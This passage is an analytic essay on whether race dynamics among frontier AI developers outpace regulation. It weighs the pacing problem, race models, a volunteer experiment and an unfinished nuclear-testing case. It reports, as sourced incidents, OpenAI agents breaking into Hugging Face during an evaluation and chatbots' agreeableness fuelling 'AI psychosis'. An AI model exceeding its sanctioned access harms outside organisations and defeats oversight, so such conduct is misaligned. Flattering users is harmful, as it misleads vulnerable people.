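# Whether competition between AI developers defeats safety regulation before serious harm arrives

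## The argument and how it can be tested

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, build the most capable general-purpose AI models, called frontier models. Each company has some reason to move faster or spend less on safety because a rival may get ahead, a pressure known as race dynamics. Some people who worry about this pressure conclude that the companies push one another forward faster than legislatures, regulators and courts can act, so safety rules come too late or are too weak to prevent serious harm.

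An Associated Press report of 4 December 2026, carried by the television station WPXI, describes a current version of the worry. Democrats are about to retake Congress and want to regulate AI, but they face "an uphill battle" because legislation moves in smaller steps than the technology. Several bills are circulating in Congress, with no consensus on which ideas could make it into a final law. President Donald Trump resists anything that might hinder an industry he regards as critical to global competition, and the accord he and six technology executives signed in September is voluntary. But Nat Purser, who directs US policy at a group that wants mandatory audits of frontier developers, is more optimistic about federal rules than she was a year ago, partly because several states have begun to pass their own laws.

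### Five premises and a conclusion

Laid out step by step, the argument goes like this:

1. Rivalry lowers each developer's safety effort. A company that spends an extra three months on testing may lose its lead to one that doesn't.
2. Rivalry speeds up capability.
3. Law passes through slow stages. Someone has to notice a danger, draft a rule, get it adopted, bring it into application and enforce it.
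4. Rivalry also weakens or delays the law itself, because companies and governments oppose rules that their competitors, often foreign ones, will not have to obey.
5. Serious harm comes before the law takes effect.

Conclusion: regulation fails to prevent serious harm.

Premise 5 is almost enough on its own to establish the conclusion. Premises 1 to 4 explain why premise 5 should be true and identify competition as the cause, which matters for choosing a remedy. If legislatures are slow for reasons of their own (premise 3 without premise 4), a truce between developers would slow the technology but would not speed up the law. The conclusion is also narrower than it sounds, since a law passed after one accident may still prevent later ones.

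Premise 2 also needs care. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, and others have found that the length of tasks models can complete has doubled every three to four months since 2024. We can't tell from this trend how much of the speed comes from rivalry.

### The pacing problem

The usual support for premise 3 comes from Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University. He uses the term "pacing problem" for technology changing faster than the institutions meant to govern it, as he explained in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018). The full account is in a book he co-edited, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011), where his own chapter divides the problem into two parts.

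One problem is that legislators write laws for current conditions. In 1990 the US Congress amended the Clean Air Act so that states faced harsher requirements the further they were from meeting the existing ozone standard. The Act also required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that standard every five years. When the agency changed it in 1997, the requirements scaled to the old standard stopped making sense, and much litigation followed.

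The institutions are also getting slower. A legislature can take up only a few of the issues before it, often acts only in the brief period after a crisis, and may not return to the subject for decades. Agencies need more and more analysis to defend each new rule in court, a problem administrative lawyers call ossification. Courts follow precedent by design, and a single case can take years. In 2001, the appeals court in the American antitrust case against Microsoft complained that it was judging conduct six years old, which it thought close to an eternity in the computer industry. In the abstract of his chapter, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, Marchant says that some problems consequently fall under obsolete rules and others escape meaningful oversight.

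This is decent evidence for premise 3, but it is weaker than its reputation suggests. Marchant describes his examples as anecdotal and grants that scholars dispute the extent and causes of ossification. Much of the remaining evidence consists of quotations from experts on nanotechnology, genetics and the internet who say that law is lagging in their fields. He does not trace an injury to the delay in either the ozone case or the Microsoft case. He attributes the slowness to gridlock, procedure and precedent, which have little to do with competition between developers and so do not support premise 4.

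Elsewhere in the book, Braden Allenby, an engineer and one of its co-editors, makes an argument closer to premise 4. He argues that cultures that embrace a technology will, all else equal, come to dominate cultures that try to block it. He infers that stopping technological change is difficult and perhaps impossible. Allenby presents this as a broad historical tendency and is writing about rivalry between societies, not firms, but the same idea is recognisably behind Trump's objection.

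Marchant sees two solutions: slowing the technology or making the law more adaptable. Based on history, he thinks a technology with large economic or military value can't be slowed. Phil Aroneanu, who runs the American campaign group Irreplaceable, disagrees. His group wants a halt to all frontier AI development, and he told the Associated Press that a pause would give Congress time to write good legislation.

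### The Collingridge dilemma

The pacing problem is often discussed alongside an older idea that supports the argument less than it first appears to. In *The social control of technology*, David Collingridge (1980) described the dilemma of control. Nobody can predict a technology's social consequences early in its life, he wrote, and by the time people discover the bad ones, the technology is often too much a part of economic and social life to control. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) reproduces the passage. Evgeny Morozov, in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012), quotes the best-known formulation: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". Once the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive.

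People who fear a race between AI developers rely on the late half of the dilemma, that a technology is harder to control once it is widely used. If rivalry speeds up adoption, regulators have less time to act while control is still easy. But the early half is a reason not to regulate early. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that young technologies are still changing and that their effects become visible only as people deploy them and scale them up, so a legislature that acts before then has to guess what those effects will be.

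A legislature that regulates early can guess badly. In 1958 Congress passed the Delaney Clause, which banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. Lawmakers at the time thought carcinogens were rare and could be removed from the diet completely. Scientists soon suspected that at least half of all chemicals cause some cancer in animals at very high doses, and that most natural foods contain traces of such chemicals. Regulators tried to exempt trivial risks, but the courts refused to let them, and Congress did not update the statute until 1996. Marchant counts this as a case of law lagging behind science, but it is equally a case of Congress making a rule too early and then being slow to change it.

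Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, give examples of mispredicted AI risks in a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. Many people predicted that AI would soon be used to manipulate elections, but Narayanan and Kapoor judge that this risk has not materialised. Few people predicted the spread of AI companions, or the "AI psychosis" that they connect with chatbots' tendency to agree with their users. A legislature that had acted on the predictions would have regulated election manipulation and overlooked the risks from chatbots.

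The dilemma does not justify doing nothing. Collingridge's remedy was to prefer decisions that people can reverse later, and he listed competition among the things that make a mature technology hard to change. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on governing AI under uncertainty, adds that uncertainty makes delay tempting, but delay has risks too.

### What counts as ineffective, and what counts as serious harm

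"Regulation fails" can mean three things. A rule may come too late, as any remedy for Microsoft's conduct was bound to. It may demand too little. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Afterward, the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* pointed to key limitations in the European Union's reporting duty and warned that similar incidents could go unreported. Or a rule may go unenforced. Before 1990, for instance, Congress had repeatedly failed to make American states comply with air-quality standards that were already law. These failures need different remedies, since drafting a rule faster does not help if no agency enforces it.

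Serious harm also comes in grades, and the argument can succeed for one and fail for another.

- Death or injury of individuals. The chatbot cases belong here. Harm arrived before most observers had seen the danger, let alone written a rule, so premise 5 looks right. Ignorance explains the delay at least as well as rivalry does, however.
- Damage to outside organisations or infrastructure. The Hugging Face intrusion is the plainest example. It happened while legislators were still arguing about what to require, and here too premise 5 has a good claim to be true.
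- Mass-casualty or irreversible harm. For AI this is still a forecast, and the argument could fail. In an essay of May 2026, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan note that a biological attacker needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill as well as information. A law that requires better screening of synthetic biology orders could stop such an attack even if every rule aimed at AI developers came too late.

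The lesser harms may help prevent the greatest one. If legislatures mostly act after a crisis, as Marchant says, then a damaging but survivable accident can lead them to pass a rule before a catastrophe. The claims that harm always precedes law and that law arrives in time could then both be true of the same decade, if the first refers to the accident and the second to the catastrophe.

### Five dates

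To test the argument on actual cases, we need to know the order of events. Five dates are enough for a first reading: the first credible warning, the adoption of a rule, the day the rule began to apply, its first enforcement, and the first serious harm. The time from the first warning to the first enforcement is the regulatory lag. Where the harm falls among the other four dates gives a rough diagnosis.

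| First serious harm falls | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| before the first credible warning | Nobody knew enough to act, which is the early half of Collingridge's dilemma |
| between warning and adoption | The legislature or agency was slow or unwilling |
| between adoption and application | The transition period was too long |
| between application and first enforcement | The regulator or court was slow, or the rule demanded too little |
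| after first enforcement | The rule was in time but too weak, or did not cover the danger |

People will disagree about which warning was the first credible one, and moving that date by five years can turn a quick response into a slow one. First enforcement is a strict end point, because a firm may change its behaviour as soon as a rule applies, or even before. Rules that impose damages or penalties after harm occurs need different treatment from rules that apply beforehand, such as tests, licences and audits. Courts can't award damages until someone has been harmed, so liability rules should be judged by whether the threat of a lawsuit changed what companies did before then. The dates also show only that a lag existed. Showing that rivalry caused it takes other evidence, such as the reasons companies and officials gave at the time.

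### Does harm wait for use?

Narayanan and Kapoor make the main objection to premise 5. In their view, benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when a laboratory develops it, and deployment is slow. According to a summary in Jotwell, a journal of legal scholars' reviews, they distinguish the invention of a new model or method, the innovation that turns it into a useful product, and the diffusion of that product through society, each with its own speed limits. Self-driving cars took two decades because safety concerns restricted how quickly developers could expand testing on real roads. A commercial tool for predicting sepsis did well in its maker's validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals, and such failures make hospitals cautious. Slides by Narayanan make the same point about chatbots, citing figures from August 2024 that 40% of American adults used generative AI,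 but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

If that is right, premise 5 could be false even if premises 2 and 3 are true. Capability would advance faster than the law, but harm would develop slowly enough to give legislators years to watch the technology spread and correct problems.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very rapid progress, disputes this. The group argues that the most aggressive adopters set the pace and that Narayanan and Kapoor have looked at the most careful ones. Hospitals may hesitate over a sepsis predictor, but the group cites a survey in which 76% of doctors already used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without asking their institutions. Such surveys count users, not hours of use, so they do not really refute Narayanan's figures. The group's better point is that AI companies are the first to use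 their own models, are good at using them, and face little regulation, so the obstacles that slow hospitals do not slow them.

The Hugging Face intrusion is an example of what had been a prediction, that AI could cause harm before any customer had bought a product or reorganised an office around it. METR reported in August 2026 that the agents were taking part in a cyber evaluation when they broke in. Even if running agents in a test counts as deployment, so that harm still follows use, this kind of use begins as soon as the model works. Legislators would not have the years that the objection assumes.

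Kapoor and Narayanan had narrowed their claim by then. In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they say that their argument about slow diffusion concerns jobs and the economy, and that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. For misuse, they rely instead on resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Measures to build resilience include paying people who report software flaws, testing the defences of schools and power grids, and screening biological orders. They prefer this approach to restricting what companies may release, partly because they think restrictions would delay wide access to similar capabilities by a few months at most.

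Resilience may well be the better policy, but premise 3 still applies to their proposal. It requires a government to pass laws, find money and coordinate many agencies, and they acknowledge that the American federal government is not known for doing these things well. A ban on releasing a model might need only an order from the president, whereas resilience requires more from slow institutions, and requires it sooner.

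## What models and an experiment say about racing and regulation

The usual argument that rivalry lowers safety effort (premise 1) is based on a game called the prisoner's dilemma. In this version, two developers each decide whether to test carefully or cut corners. If both test carefully, each earns 3. If both cut corners, each earns 1, because their products fail more often. If only one cuts corners, it reaches the market first and earns 4, while the careful developer earns nothing. Cutting corners is the better choice whatever the rival does, since 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Both developers therefore cut corners and earn 1, although each would have earned 3 if both had tested carefully.

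A fine of 2 for cutting corners would solve the problem. A developer that cut corners while its rival tested carefully would earn 2 instead of 4, so both developers would test carefully and earn 3. The prisoner's dilemma therefore explains why developers might need regulation, but it gives no reason to think regulation will fail.

The result also depends on the payoffs. If a developer that cut corners alone earned only 2, perhaps because an accident would ruin it along with everyone else, each developer would prefer to be careful as long as it trusted the other to do the same. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and a credible promise may be enough to solve it. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a LessWrong essay by a philosophy teacher, disputes the usual label and lets readers enter their own estimates of the chance of catastrophe. Much of the formal work on AI races aims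 to find out which game the developers are playing.

### How much safety a leader can afford

The best-known model, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), describes a contest to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works instead of causing a disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.4 has a 60% chance of causing one.

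Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. The leader wants to be as safe as possible while still winning. Write *s* for its safety level and *e* for enmity. To overtake, the second team must cut its own safety to just below *s* minus the lead. It would then win, and its expected payoff would be the chance that its AI works, or about *s* − lead. If it lets the leader win instead, the leader succeeds with probability *s* and the second team gets 1 − *e* from that success, an expected payoff of (1 − *e*)*s*. The second team is indifferent when

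*s* − lead = (1 − *e*)*s*, and therefore *s* = lead / *e*.

In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, the leader chooses the highest level of safety at which the second team wouldn't gain by overtaking it, since anything lower would be an unnecessary risk. Safety can't exceed 1, so a leader whose lead is larger than the enmity takes every precaution.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. At that level, the second team gains nothing by overtaking. It would have to drop to a safety level of about 0.2, which would be worth 0.2 to it, and letting the leader win is worth the same (0.5 × 0.4). Either doubling the lead or halving the enmity reduces the chance of disaster to 20%.

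| Chance of disaster | Lead of 0.1 | Lead of 0.2 | Lead of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity of 0.25 | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| Enmity of 0.5 | 80% | 60% | 20% |
| Enmity of 1 | 90% | 80% | 60% |

The leader in this model knows exactly how dangerous its AI is and would prefer to be safer. A law that forced both teams to take full precautions would help them both. In the example, the leader's expected payoff would rise from 0.4 to 1 and the second team's from 0.2 to 0.5.

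Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when each team draws its capability at random between 0 and some maximum. A high maximum means skill matters more than corner-cutting. If the maximum and the enmity are both 0.5, two teams that know each other's capabilities face an average disaster risk of 67%, and five teams face 83%. Raising the maximum to 2 lowers the two-team risk to 23%.

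What the teams know also affects the risk. With the maximum again at 0.5, the risk for two teams is 50% if neither knows any team's capability, including its own, and 78% if each knows only its own. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information is dangerous in a race, although in this example the risk is lower when the teams know both capabilities than when each knows only its own.

None of these percentages is a forecast. The model has no regulator, and it assumes that the first AI decides everything, that every precaution slows a team down, and that each team chooses its safety level once.

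### When regulation helps, and when it costs more than it saves

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) added a simple regulator and a longer race. Developers must complete a number of steps, each of which earns a small benefit, and the first to finish wins a large prize. A safe developer pays for precautions and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe one skips them and moves faster, say at 1.5. The unsafe developer risks a setback that wipes out its earnings, and this becomes more likely the more often it skips precautions. At each step, the regulator also has some chance of catching it and taking away that step's benefit.

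Han and colleagues simulate a population of developers to see which behaviour spreads. Some developers are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others start safe and then copy whatever their rival did last. The model does not assume that developers calculate perfectly. They tend to imitate those who are doing better, with occasional mistakes and experiments.

In a short race, the prize is worth far more than the benefits along the way. Whether regulation helps then depends on where the risk of a setback falls relative to two thresholds.

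The lower threshold is the risk of a setback above which developers as a group would do better if everyone were safe. If everyone is unsafe and moves at speed *s*, the prize arrives *s* times sooner, but a developer keeps it only if it avoids a setback. If *p* is the chance of a setback for a developer that always skips precautions, the group does better with everyone safe when *s*(1 − *p*) < 1, or equivalently when *p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

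The upper threshold is the value of *p* above which safe behaviour spreads without help. A safe developer gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one. Adding the two cases together, the unsafe developer gets three times as much. Its speed multiplies that advantage by *s*, and its setbacks reduce it to a fraction 1 − *p*. Safe behaviour therefore spreads without help only if 3*s*(1 − *p*) is below 1, which means *p* must be greater than 1 − 1/(3*s*).

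For a speed of 1.5, the risk thresholds are about 33% and 78%. Above 78%, developers take precautions to protect themselves, so regulation is unnecessary. Between the thresholds, they would all be better off acting safely but drift towards unsafe behaviour, so regulation helps. Below 33%, the gain from speed is worth the risk, and a rule that slows everyone down does more harm than good.

Han and colleagues measure welfare as the average payoff of the developers in the race, so their result shows only that regulation below the lower threshold harms developers more than it helps them. A company may accept a 20% chance of ruin for a large enough prize, but that doesn't make the gamble acceptable if a setback would also injure bystanders. If the calculation counted those injuries, the lower threshold would fall and regulation would help in more cases. They also tested setbacks that spread to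 other developers in the race and found the same results.

Neither threshold contains the probability of getting caught. In a short race, losing the benefit from one step is trivial next to the prize, so a modest penalty hardly changes behaviour, even if the regulator often catches offenders. A rule would have to put the prize itself at risk, for instance by keeping an unsafe product off the market. In a long race, the steady earnings matter more than the prize, so frequent detection does deter unsafe behaviour. Under some conditions, developers in a long race are too cautious, and Han and colleagues say that more risk-taking would improve welfare.

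To apply the model's thresholds, a regulator needs to know how long the race is, how much speed developers gain by skipping precautions and how likely they are to suffer a setback. Han and colleagues cite the Collingridge dilemma as the reason for using a model, because there isn't enough data about an early technology. But the same lack of data makes it hard to tell which side of the thresholds the real race is on.

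### How a weak rule can lower safety

Regulation can also fail without a race. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. The regulator announces a minimum safety level for one or both of them, and they bargain over how to divide the revenue. The general-purpose developer then builds its model, and the specialist decides how much to improve it. Safety costs both companies money, but a safer product also earns more.

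An example with invented numbers shows what can go wrong. It uses the equations from the simplest version of their model and keeps the revenue split fixed at half each. Each company receives 1 for every unit of safety in the final product, and adding safety costs the square of the amount added. Without a rule, each company adds 0.5, so the final product has a safety level of 1 and each company makes 0.75 after costs.

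Now suppose that the regulator requires the specialist to deliver a product with a safety level of at least 0.9. The product already exceeds that level, but the general-purpose developer now knows that the specialist must reach 0.9 whatever happens. It can therefore stop spending on safety and make a profit of 0.9 instead of 0.75. The specialist brings the product up only to the legal minimum, because each additional unit of safety would cost it more than it earned. Safety falls from 1 to 0.9, and the specialist's profit falls from 0.75 to 0.09.

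Suppose instead that the regulator requires a safety level of 0.55 from the general-purpose developer and 1.1 from the final product. Each company then adds 0.55, safety rises to 1.1, and each makes about 0.80, more than without regulation. Each company gains when the other is committed to a little more safety, and the law commits them both.

Laufer and colleagues prove that the backfiring can occur whenever, without a rule, the general-purpose developer would have spent something on safety and the specialist would have made a profit. In one of their examples, which has three specialists and counts performance as well as safety, a rule for the specialists alone made two of the three products less safe. A rule for the general-purpose developer alone made all three slightly safer. Rules for both kept that improvement and raised the safety of the least safe product further.

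The paper gives a good account of rules that demand too little, one of the three ways in which regulation can be ineffective. But it is not evidence that races defeat regulation, because the general-purpose developer in its model has no competitor. The developer cuts its spending because somebody else has to make up the difference.

### More firms, more speed

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but slows the firm down.

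Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed and raises the chance that AGI is catastrophic when it arrives. They also find that once the number of firms passes a critical level, the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, yet firms go on racing. This can be rational because a firm that drops out would still suffer a catastrophe caused by a rival.

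Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI more or less dangerous depends on whether the industry is above or below the critical number. Limiting resources such as computing power could therefore reduce the danger in one market and increase it in another. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues think several policies can help in some circumstances, including mergers, regulation of resources, ways for firms to bind themselves, and cautious entry by a public developer. Mergers would be awkward for a government to adopt as a policy because competition authorities would usually see having fewer firms as a drawback.

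### When two firms can agree to go slower

Most race models make restraint look hopeless because each developer chooses only once, whereas real companies can watch each other and change their plans. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that choose their speed at every moment, from a complete pause to a full race. Safety research advances at a steady rate that is slower than the firms' top speed. There is no danger unless a firm goes beyond the level that safety research has reached, at which point both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

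Both firms race when that risk is low. When it is high, racing is no longer stable and the firms can keep to the pace of safety research. In between, either outcome can last, because each firm does what it expects the other to do. This middle case is much closer to the assurance game than to the prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose that profits grow by 4% a year if both firms race, and that safety research moves at half their top speed. If both firms keep pace with safety research, profits grow by 2% a year. Racing therefore adds two percentage points of growth, so going slower is better for both firms once racing exposes them to an effective disaster risk of more than 2% a year. Fudenberg and Koh construct their pacing strategy only for risks at or above this level. Under that strategy, if one firm cheats and pulls ahead, the other races until it catches up, so the cheater can't expect to keep its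 lead unchallenged.

Faster safety research and greater patience both favour restraint. But firms may still race even when safety research advances almost as fast as they can race. Because racing and restraint are both stable outcomes, moving the firms from racing to restraint may require some other source of confidence, such as an enforceable agreement.

Fudenberg and Koh disagree with Armstrong and colleagues about the value of information. They consider a firm that can hide new capabilities for a time before deploying them. A longer delay lets the firm build a larger lead before its rival notices, which makes cheating more tempting. Transparency about internal models therefore makes restraint easier. In Armstrong's race, a team that learns how close its rival is can only adjust its precautions, because there is no later round in which to retaliate or make peace. AI companies release models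 repeatedly and revise their plans in response to one another, so Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions seem closer to the industry on this point.

This result weakens premise 1, since rivals who fear the same disaster may slow down without any government telling them to. This holds even if they don't care about the public, because the firms in the model count only their own lost profits. But the rivals must know how large the risk is and agree about it. A firm that thinks the danger is trivial will behave as if it were in the low-risk case, whatever its rival believes.

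### How large the effect might be

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the difference between a race and a common rule. The model covers the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies each choose what share of their computing power to devote to making models more capable. Each also devotes 5% to safety research and uses the rest to serve customers. A company that arrives early has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company ruins all of them.

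In Gan's main case, racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research, get through the period in 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. The common rule that maximises their joint payoff would cut capability research to 0.06% of computing power, lengthening the period to 69 months and reducing the risk to 6%. Capability research would nearly halt at first, although the companies' computing power doubles every six months in the model. If a common rule could delay arrival by at most a year, the best one would leave the risk at 47%.

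The companies race because each gets the full benefit of being early but bears only part of the risk. A racing company accepts another month of delay only if this reduces the industry's summed monthly risk by at least 8.3 percentage points. Under the common rule, a reduction of 0.25 points is enough. Without commercial competition, the companies' separate choices would produce a 12% risk. If they still competed but each fully accounted for the danger from its own research, the risk would be 33%.

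One company slowing down alone reduces the risk much less than a rule for everyone. If one of the three slows to the common-rule level, its rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. Two competitors instead of three would race more slowly and face a 53% risk, while four or five would go as fast as the model allows and face 81%. Gan finds one exception to the need for a common rule. If every company published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the coordinated pace. He acknowledges that actual releases are late and incomplete, and that foreign rivals can read them.

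These numbers are very precise for such uncertain quantities. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan calls his own scenario illustrative. With a starting risk of 25%, the common rule still lowers the risk, to about 4%, but there is much less to gain. More importantly, Gan assumes that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research and then calculates how strong the contest must be to make them do so, so the model can't be evidence that the contest is actually that strong.

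Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord of September 2026, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that sets no limit on speed. He concludes that it will not slow the race, because every company still gains as much as before from moving faster. That conclusion follows almost directly from how he set up the model. His result on audits is more informative. If audits led every company to raise the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5% to 25%, the companies would respond by raising the share for capability research from 50% to 75%, yet the risk would still fall from 75% to 54%. Gan presents this as a limit on what the accord can achieve, since the same safety share under a common rule would leave a risk of only 4%. But a fall of 21 points would be a very good result for a voluntary agreement. It is doubtful whether audits without penalties would make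 companies devote five times as much computing power to safety, and the model does not address that question.

### People playing the race

All of this is theory, and there is little direct evidence of how people behave in such a race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, July 2026) reports a test with volunteers recruited online. The main analysis covers 338 people, who played in pairs as companies developing a technology.

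In each round, both players chose between Safe, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also paid more immediately. Two Safe players earned 1 unit each, and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player earned 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose all their earnings from the game. The chance of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

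After the opening round, players chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time when the maximum risk was 60% and 56.4% when it was 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted before collecting data that players would choose Unsafe less often at the higher risk. A separate test of people's willingness to gamble also did not predict how they would play. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time, a small to moderate difference from the other groups of about a third of a standard deviation.

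The lack of a difference between the 60% and 90% groups doesn't fit the theory well. With a speed of 1.5, Han and colleagues' thresholds were 33% and 78%, so the three groups fall roughly into the model's three zones. At 10%, two players who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 units each, slightly more than the 59 that two Safe players would get, so a regulator had nothing to fix. Two Unsafe players could expect only 27 units at 60% and 7 at 90%. To protect themselves, players at 90% should have been much more careful than those at 60%, but on average they weren't.

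Fernández Domingos and Han found no support for their predictions and then looked for other patterns. The clearest was imitation. In their main analysis, a player who had just chosen Safe had almost twice the odds of choosing Unsafe next if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe rather than Safe. But the increase in the odds was only about a third, and just short of statistical significance, in the type of analysis they had registered in advance. That analysis allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout, so some of the apparent imitation may be due to reckless players being paired with each other.

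The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is weaker still. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step ahead was associated with about 26% lower odds of choosing Unsafe. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the researchers left out each player's opening choice (p = 0.113). In a simpler analysis that doesn't separate players by what they had just chosen, players who were further ahead were if anything slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. The claim is a reasonable hypothesis to test next, but this experiment does not establish it.

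The experiment also could not test whether rivalry makes people less careful, as Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge, because every participant had a rival and only the maximum risk changed between groups. Testing this would require some people to play without a rival, or for a smaller prize.

Firms differ from the volunteers in ways that could make them take more risk or less. A company has lawyers, customers, insurers and employees who can object to a risk, and it may lose billions if it misjudges one, while the volunteers were playing for a bonus of at most £5 over the whole session. But a company's investors can punish it for falling behind, and much of the damage from its mistakes may fall on other people. In the experiment, only the player who took the risk could suffer from it. The game also had no regulator, so we can't learn from it how players would respond to one.

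### What can make safety pay

In the race models of Armstrong, Han and Bueno de Mesquita, precautions slow a developer down. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that companies in competitive industries often have good reasons to take precautions anyway. Customers avoid products they think are dangerous, so a reputation for safety can be worth money. Liability law makes a company pay for injuries it causes. Regulation can make precautions a condition of selling the product, in which case skipping them doesn't get a company to market sooner.

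These incentives change the payoffs of the game. In the opening example, a developer that cut corners alone earned 4. If it expected lawsuits or lost customers to reduce that by 2, the prisoner's dilemma would disappear, just as it did with the fine. Gan's case in which every company takes full account of the danger from its own research resembles a perfect liability rule, and it reduces the risk from 75% to 33% even though the companies still compete commercially.

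But actual liability is far from perfect, because a company can't pay damages larger than its assets, and after a large enough catastrophe there may be nobody to sue or be sued. Customers can stop using a chatbot that gives them bad advice, but they can't easily judge whether a laboratory contains its models properly, and the people at risk may not be customers. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield accept that ordinary incentives may be too weak for AI and that competition could then lead companies to invest too little in safety. These incentives are probably most useful against visible harm to individuals and least useful against mass-casualty or irreversible harm.

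Where they are too weak, the companies have a collective action problem, meaning that all would gain from restraint but each is tempted to leave it to the others. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield list five things that make cooperation more likely:

- the companies trust one another;
- they gain a lot if everyone cooperates;
- a company that cooperates alone doesn't lose much;
- a company that cheats doesn't gain much;
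- everyone loses a lot if nobody cooperates.

The list applies to the models. Fudenberg and Koh's shared disaster is a large loss for everyone, and transparency reduces the gain from cheating. In Armstrong's race, enmity makes cooperation harder because it makes a rival's success worth less to each developer. Gan's commercial prize is a large reward for cheating, so he doubts that a voluntary pledge on speed would hold. Regulation can also support cooperation, because a company that expects its rivals to be inspected has less to fear from being careful.

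### Which premises the models support

The models support premise 1 when precautions slow development, the first to arrive gains a large advantage, and nothing else rewards safety. Rivals then take fewer precautions than they would all prefer. Fudenberg and Koh show that this conclusion can fail when rivals share a large enough risk. The experiment adds little because it had no condition without rivalry.

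Premise 2, that rivalry speeds up capability, also has conditional support. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, progress is faster when resources are divided among more firms, and in Gan's main case three companies finish about four times sooner than they would under a common rule. None of these models uses the data needed to measure how much rivalry has accelerated actual AI development.

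The models offer almost no evidence on the claims about law. The regulator in Laufer's model announces its rules before anyone builds anything, and Gan's common rule applies from the first day. Nobody has to draft a bill, find a majority or train inspectors, so the models don't test premise 3. They don't test premise 4 either, because the developers can't lobby. The simpler games even suggest that developers should welcome a rule that binds all of them, as both teams in Armstrong's race would. Premise 4 therefore needs a further assumption, such as a foreign rival outside the rule, a company that expects to win if nobody interferes, or disagreement about how large the danger is.

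For premise 5, whether harm comes before law depends on dates that the modeller has to supply, including when the legislature acts. In Gan's main case, three quarters of the danger falls in roughly the last three months of an 18-month race. A legislature that acted within a year of the start would be in time for most of that danger, but one that took two years would be too late for all of it.

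## Nuclear tests in the atmosphere, 1945 to 1963

A race model has to assume when events happen, but the dates for nuclear testing are on record. The United States, the Soviet Union and later Britain exploded hundreds of nuclear weapons in the open air, partly to keep up with one another, and radioactive fallout came down on people all over the world. The three governments agreed to stop in 1963, 18 years after the first test and nine years after an accident in the Pacific made the danger public.

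*Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation* (2000), by the United Nations' scientific committee on radiation (UNSCEAR), has the fullest count. It lists 504 nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, including the two bombs that the United States dropped on Japan but excluding 39 safety tests that had no nuclear yield. A bomb's yield is its explosive energy, measured in megatons (millions of tons of TNT). The fission yield, the part that comes from splitting heavy atoms, is the better guide to fallout. The totals below are sums of the committee's figures for each period.

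| Period | Explosions | Total yield (megatons) | Fission yield (megatons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1945 to 1953 | 56 | 13 | 7 |
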